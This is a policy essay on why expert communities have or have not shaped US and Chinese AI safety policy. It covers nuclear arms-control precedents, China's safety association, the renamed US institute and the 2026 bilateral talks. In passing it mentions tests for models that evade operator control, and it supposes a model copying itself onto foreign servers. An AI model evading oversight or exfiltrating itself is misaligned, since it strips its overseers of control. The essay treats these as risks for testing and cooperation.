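Kalish examined why a transnational coalition of researchers and advocates failed to gain lasting influence over AI policy in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. The Biden administration was at first receptive to safety regulation, but political fragmentation and pressure for deregulation eroded that support. The US government then went back to treating AI mainly as something to deploy for strategic advantage. The Chinese state backed principles of AI ethics and brought some of the experts into its institutions, but it put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concluded that states can sideline even a robust community of experts if its agenda conflicts with the states' own ideas about power and technological dominance.

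Great-power rivalry does not explain these two cases very well. Biden's administration was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China when it took up AI safety in 2023, so rivalry alone cannot account for the later change of policy. The change of president is a simpler explanation. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require tests mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. The Communist Party would want to control such content even without a foreign rival. The view that leaders' existing aims decide which ideas they adopt fits both cases at least as well as realism does.

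Kalish's general claim also depends on the experts having been a robust community. If AI safety researchers disagree about causes and remedies, their lack of influence may only reflect that disagreement. Rivalry between states also does not always weaken experts' influence. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile in 1972 as the United States and China are now, and each signed the ABM Treaty partly because it feared the other's weapons.

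### What the nuclear precedent offers

In 2019 Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, drew more hopeful lessons from nuclear history for military uses of AI. He argued that organised epistemic communities "can effectively catalyze arms control". This fits the more defensible version of Adler's claim, in which experts supply an option that governments adopt for their own reasons. But anyone who thinks the ABM Treaty was simply a trade of interceptors for missiles has little reason to expect more from AI experts.

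Maas also concluded, more pessimistically, that many military AI systems would remain prone to "normal accidents", which complex and tightly linked systems produce sooner or later however carefully people run them. He therefore considered assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. This is awkward because human control is the principle Washington and Beijing have found easiest to agree on.

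Another precedent is the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) states that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped make this possible. A lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it.

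Three cases are too few to show how much the earlier contact mattered, especially since American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better control over them. Still, the Soviet case shows that a government may want its rival's technology to be safer. It also suggests that the experts don't need to form one community, since a Soviet engineer could see that a lock was useful without sharing any American's views on missile defence.

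Many methods of making AI safer also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. RAND's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system to give answers that people rate highly. The same method can teach a system to respect freedom and equality or to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train it to do so. RAND therefore preferred exchanges on topics such as risk management and incident reporting. It thought Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it.

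The industry also differs, because private companies rather than governments developed advanced AI, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the obstacles to official talks on AI safety, points out. The paper also predicts no equivalent of the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, to focus leaders' minds. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some people consider the nuclear analogy a distraction from the new problems AI presents. That seems too strong, since the history of the permissive action link is directly relevant to whether rivals will help each other to be safe. It is a much poorer guide to what an AI treaty might limit or how anyone would check it.

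### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Under this approach, each government would act to reduce the risks of AI because it considered this essential to its own security, whatever the other did. Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will be made inside each country.

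Contact between the two countries could then help each side build safer systems, for example if they shared ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. It could also give each side some idea of what the other was doing, since leaders with no information will tend to assume that their rival is neglecting safety to win. Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other, but he thinks a long technical conversation often shows whether the people across the table have thought seriously about a risk.

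He accepts that some exchanges could help a rival build more powerful AI, and suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can yet measure safety precisely enough for this comparison, so officials would have to rely on the judgement of experts, who might well disagree.

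Much of this resembles Adler's account. His arms controllers worked out their ideas at home and passed them on through Pugwash, and Sheehan also expects the decisive arguments to take place at home. But Adler described ideas moving mostly from the United States to the Soviet Union and ending in a treaty, while Sheehan wants them to move in both directions and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. He thinks American officials could learn from China's system of registering and testing models without copying its censorship.

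The order of events also differs. In Adler's account, Washington adopted arms control before Moscow did. Chinese experts took many of their ideas about AI safety from foreign scientists and international meetings, and kept promoting them after Washington lost interest.

Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, and an example with invented numbers shows where it would fall short. If a safety test sets a country back 3 points in lost time but saves it 5 points' worth of accidents at home, its government has a reason to require the test whatever its rival does. Delaying a powerful model by six months might also set the country back 3 points, but benefit it and its rival by only 2 points each. A government that delays alone then loses 3 points and gains 2. If both delay, each loses 3 and gains 4, but each would do better still by letting the other delay alone. Safety in parallel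 would therefore produce the test but not the delay, which would need an agreement that both sides could verify.

Experts could change this result without an agreement. If Chinese scientists convinced their leaders that the delay would prevent 4 points' worth of accidents in China, Beijing would have a reason to delay on its own. This is what Haas meant by experts helping a state work out its interests, and a community within one country could do it.

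Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away from the talks if Chinese officials will do more on safety only in return for looser export controls on chips. On the realist account, a similar trade produced the ABM Treaty. That precedent does not prove him wrong, because satellites could count Soviet launchers whatever Moscow's motives for signing, while a laboratory could test its models only for show and outsiders might never know. But ruling out the trade also means giving up one of the few things Washington could offer.

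### The advisers behind China's safety institute

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its best-connected figures could already reach the government. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that published ethical norms under the science ministry in 2021, which called for keeping AI always under human control. Fu Ying, who helped present the association abroad, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

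Singer and colleagues reconstructed the association's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and joint statements and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park gave the subject more legitimacy. Max Tegmark, the American physicist and campaigner, spoke at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and several Chinese panellists then responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese safety institute. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups competed to become the national institute. The eventual solution was a network of existing organisations, which spared the government from choosing a winner.

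CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own when Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, and its website was only in English. It did not test models, though some of its members did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

There is some evidence of influence in China. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures, and Zhipu was then the only Chinese company to sign. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry later drew up a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In April 2025, the official account of a Politburo study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

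Singer and colleagues thought the association's experts might be influencing Xi's thinking. By the standard applied to the Soviet physicists, the experts' access is documented, but their influence on the leadership is only inferred. Officials could have arrived at similar language on their own, because they have long been concerned with keeping technology under control. The study also suggests that the government supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. An association with an English website can meet that need without requiring any Chinese company to test a model.

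The experts also have their strongest links with a fairly weak part of the government. According to the Asia Society, the foreign ministry relies heavily on outside advisers such as Xue's institute, but it lacks the rank to direct the internet regulator, the planning commission or the army. Risk assessments from the internet regulator probably reach the leadership faster, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it. In a centralised state, an expert who convinces the leader may need few other allies, but these scientists still have to get their argument past many agencies with their own plans.

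### How Washington redirected its institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at Bletchley in November 2023 and placed it in the Commerce Department. This looked like the start of what Haas called institutionalisation, since it gave people who knew how to test advanced models a permanent place in government. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and the institute's founding director soon resigned. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it kept many of its functions.

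The Asia Society judges that CAISI still has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their systems. But it cannot block a release, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

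The June order sets up a classified process, led by national security agencies in coordination with CAISI, to assess whether a model has advanced cyberattack capabilities. It encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order contains much less on biological weapons or loss of control. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, has already been examining Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

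These events complicate Kalish's conclusion. The Trump administration dropped the language of safety but kept the idea that experts should test powerful models before release, and applied it to the danger that most concerned its security agencies. Rivalry changed the purpose of the experts' proposal but did not eliminate it. The change does make agreement with Chinese experts harder, because two countries can share a standard of validity only if each knows what the other is testing for, and the American benchmark is secret.

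Americans who talk to Chinese experts also tend to be far from policymakers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest runner-up essay by Yaqi Li, cites the dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. After 12 rounds, its main product is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. There is no procedure for bringing these definitions into the work of the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The dialogue survived the change of president because private foundations pay for it, but Congress mostly hears from researchers who specialise in competition with China. Li argues that Chinese experts work closer to the state, which helps them at home but makes foreigners wonder whether they are giving their own opinions.

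### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with Biden's presidency. The Asia Society says it ended mainly because it was staffed by diplomats and generalists without technical expertise, although Trump's rejection of Biden's AI policy would probably have ended it anyway.

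Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the talks had begun while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments announced the channel. The Trump administration prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", a term safety researchers use for systems far beyond human ability.

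The incident channel recalls the hotline of 1963, but its intended use is less clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither government had explained what would count as an incident or how much it would tell the other. Nearly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Suppose a Chinese laboratory found that one of its models had copied itself onto foreign servers. Someone would have to decide quickly whether this was serious enough to report, and a warning would also reveal to the Americans what the model could do.

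The Asia Society had foreseen much of this in an analysis it wrote before the autumn talks. Neither government had a single body that could both test advanced models and act on the results, which the Asia Society called the "expertise-authority gap". Without such bodies, it warned, an endorsement from the two presidents would produce a channel rather than a process. Their absence also makes it hard to find matching counterparts for talks. CAISI is a government agency, while CnAISDA is a loose network, and neither could commit its country to anything. Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot properly assess a system's safety without access to it, but officials in Washington may see this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

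Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, set out more ambitious aims. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sheehan had proposed something close to this in July. Somebody had put pre-release testing on the agenda of an administration that disliked the word "safety", but the timing does not show that Sheehan or any other expert persuaded Bessent.

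Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying this had "nothing to do with competition". Earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

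Bessent's remark helps explain why the presidents could agree. Neither wants a machine to start a war without him, so they give up little by accepting the principle, and Adler and Haas found that ideas requiring little sacrifice from leaders are the most likely to be adopted. The principle also leaves open the problem Maas raised. An officer with two minutes to approve an AI-generated list of targets is involved in the decision but may have no real chance of noticing a mistake.

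### Adler's three conditions today

In Adler's account, a foreign idea could influence a government only if it reached people who could judge it, those people had the standing to defend it, and it would help their leaders get something they wanted. In AI safety, the closest equivalent to the case against missile defence is the idea that governments should have experts test powerful models before release, and that each country is safer if its rival does this too. The table gives a judgement for each government as of early December 2026.

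| Condition | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| The idea has reached people who can judge it | Partly met: CAISI and the nuclear agency can test models, but officials have had little contact with Chinese experts | Met: Chinese laboratories test for severe risks, and leading scientists know the foreign research |
| Those people have the standing to defend it | Partly met on cyberattacks, unmet on loss of control | Partly met: a few have access to senior officials, but none controls policy |
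| Leaders want something it would help them get | Partly met: they want warning of incidents but fear losing their lead | Partly met: they want control and a voice abroad, but growth comes first |

The first condition is only partly met on the American side. CAISI's staff understand the case for testing, but they also have to judge whether Chinese testing makes Americans safer, and for that they need to know the people who do it. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even when both attended the same meetings. By contrast, Millionshchikov and the other Soviet physicists met their American counterparts repeatedly over several years.

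The community's weakest point in Washington is its standing. Wiesner and his colleagues could tell President Johnson in person that a missile defence would not work, whereas the head of CAISI lost his post within a week because of where he had worked. The security agencies have more influence, so an argument about cyberattacks can get a hearing when one about AI escaping control would not. In Beijing, Yao and Xue have more personal prestige than anyone at CAISI, but no formal authority to negotiate. The Asia Society suggests watching whether China includes Zeng Yi in its delegation. His presence would be better evidence of the scientists' standing than his signature on another joint statement.

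The third condition probably matters most, and the two governments want different things. Xi's appeals for cooperation suit China because shared rules would also bind the United States, which is ahead and is trying to slow China down with export controls. Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips, and noted that it was ordering few of the chips Washington allowed it to buy. If he is right, looser export controls may be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume, and Washington has little reason to accept limits.

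The Soviet Union agreed to formal talks only when it had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. A similar delay would be more dangerous with AI, because the systems the experts want to test are improving much faster than missiles did. But testing does not have to wait for parity because, unlike the ban on missile defences, it requires neither country to give up a weapon. Each government can start testing at home and find out later whether the other has done the same.
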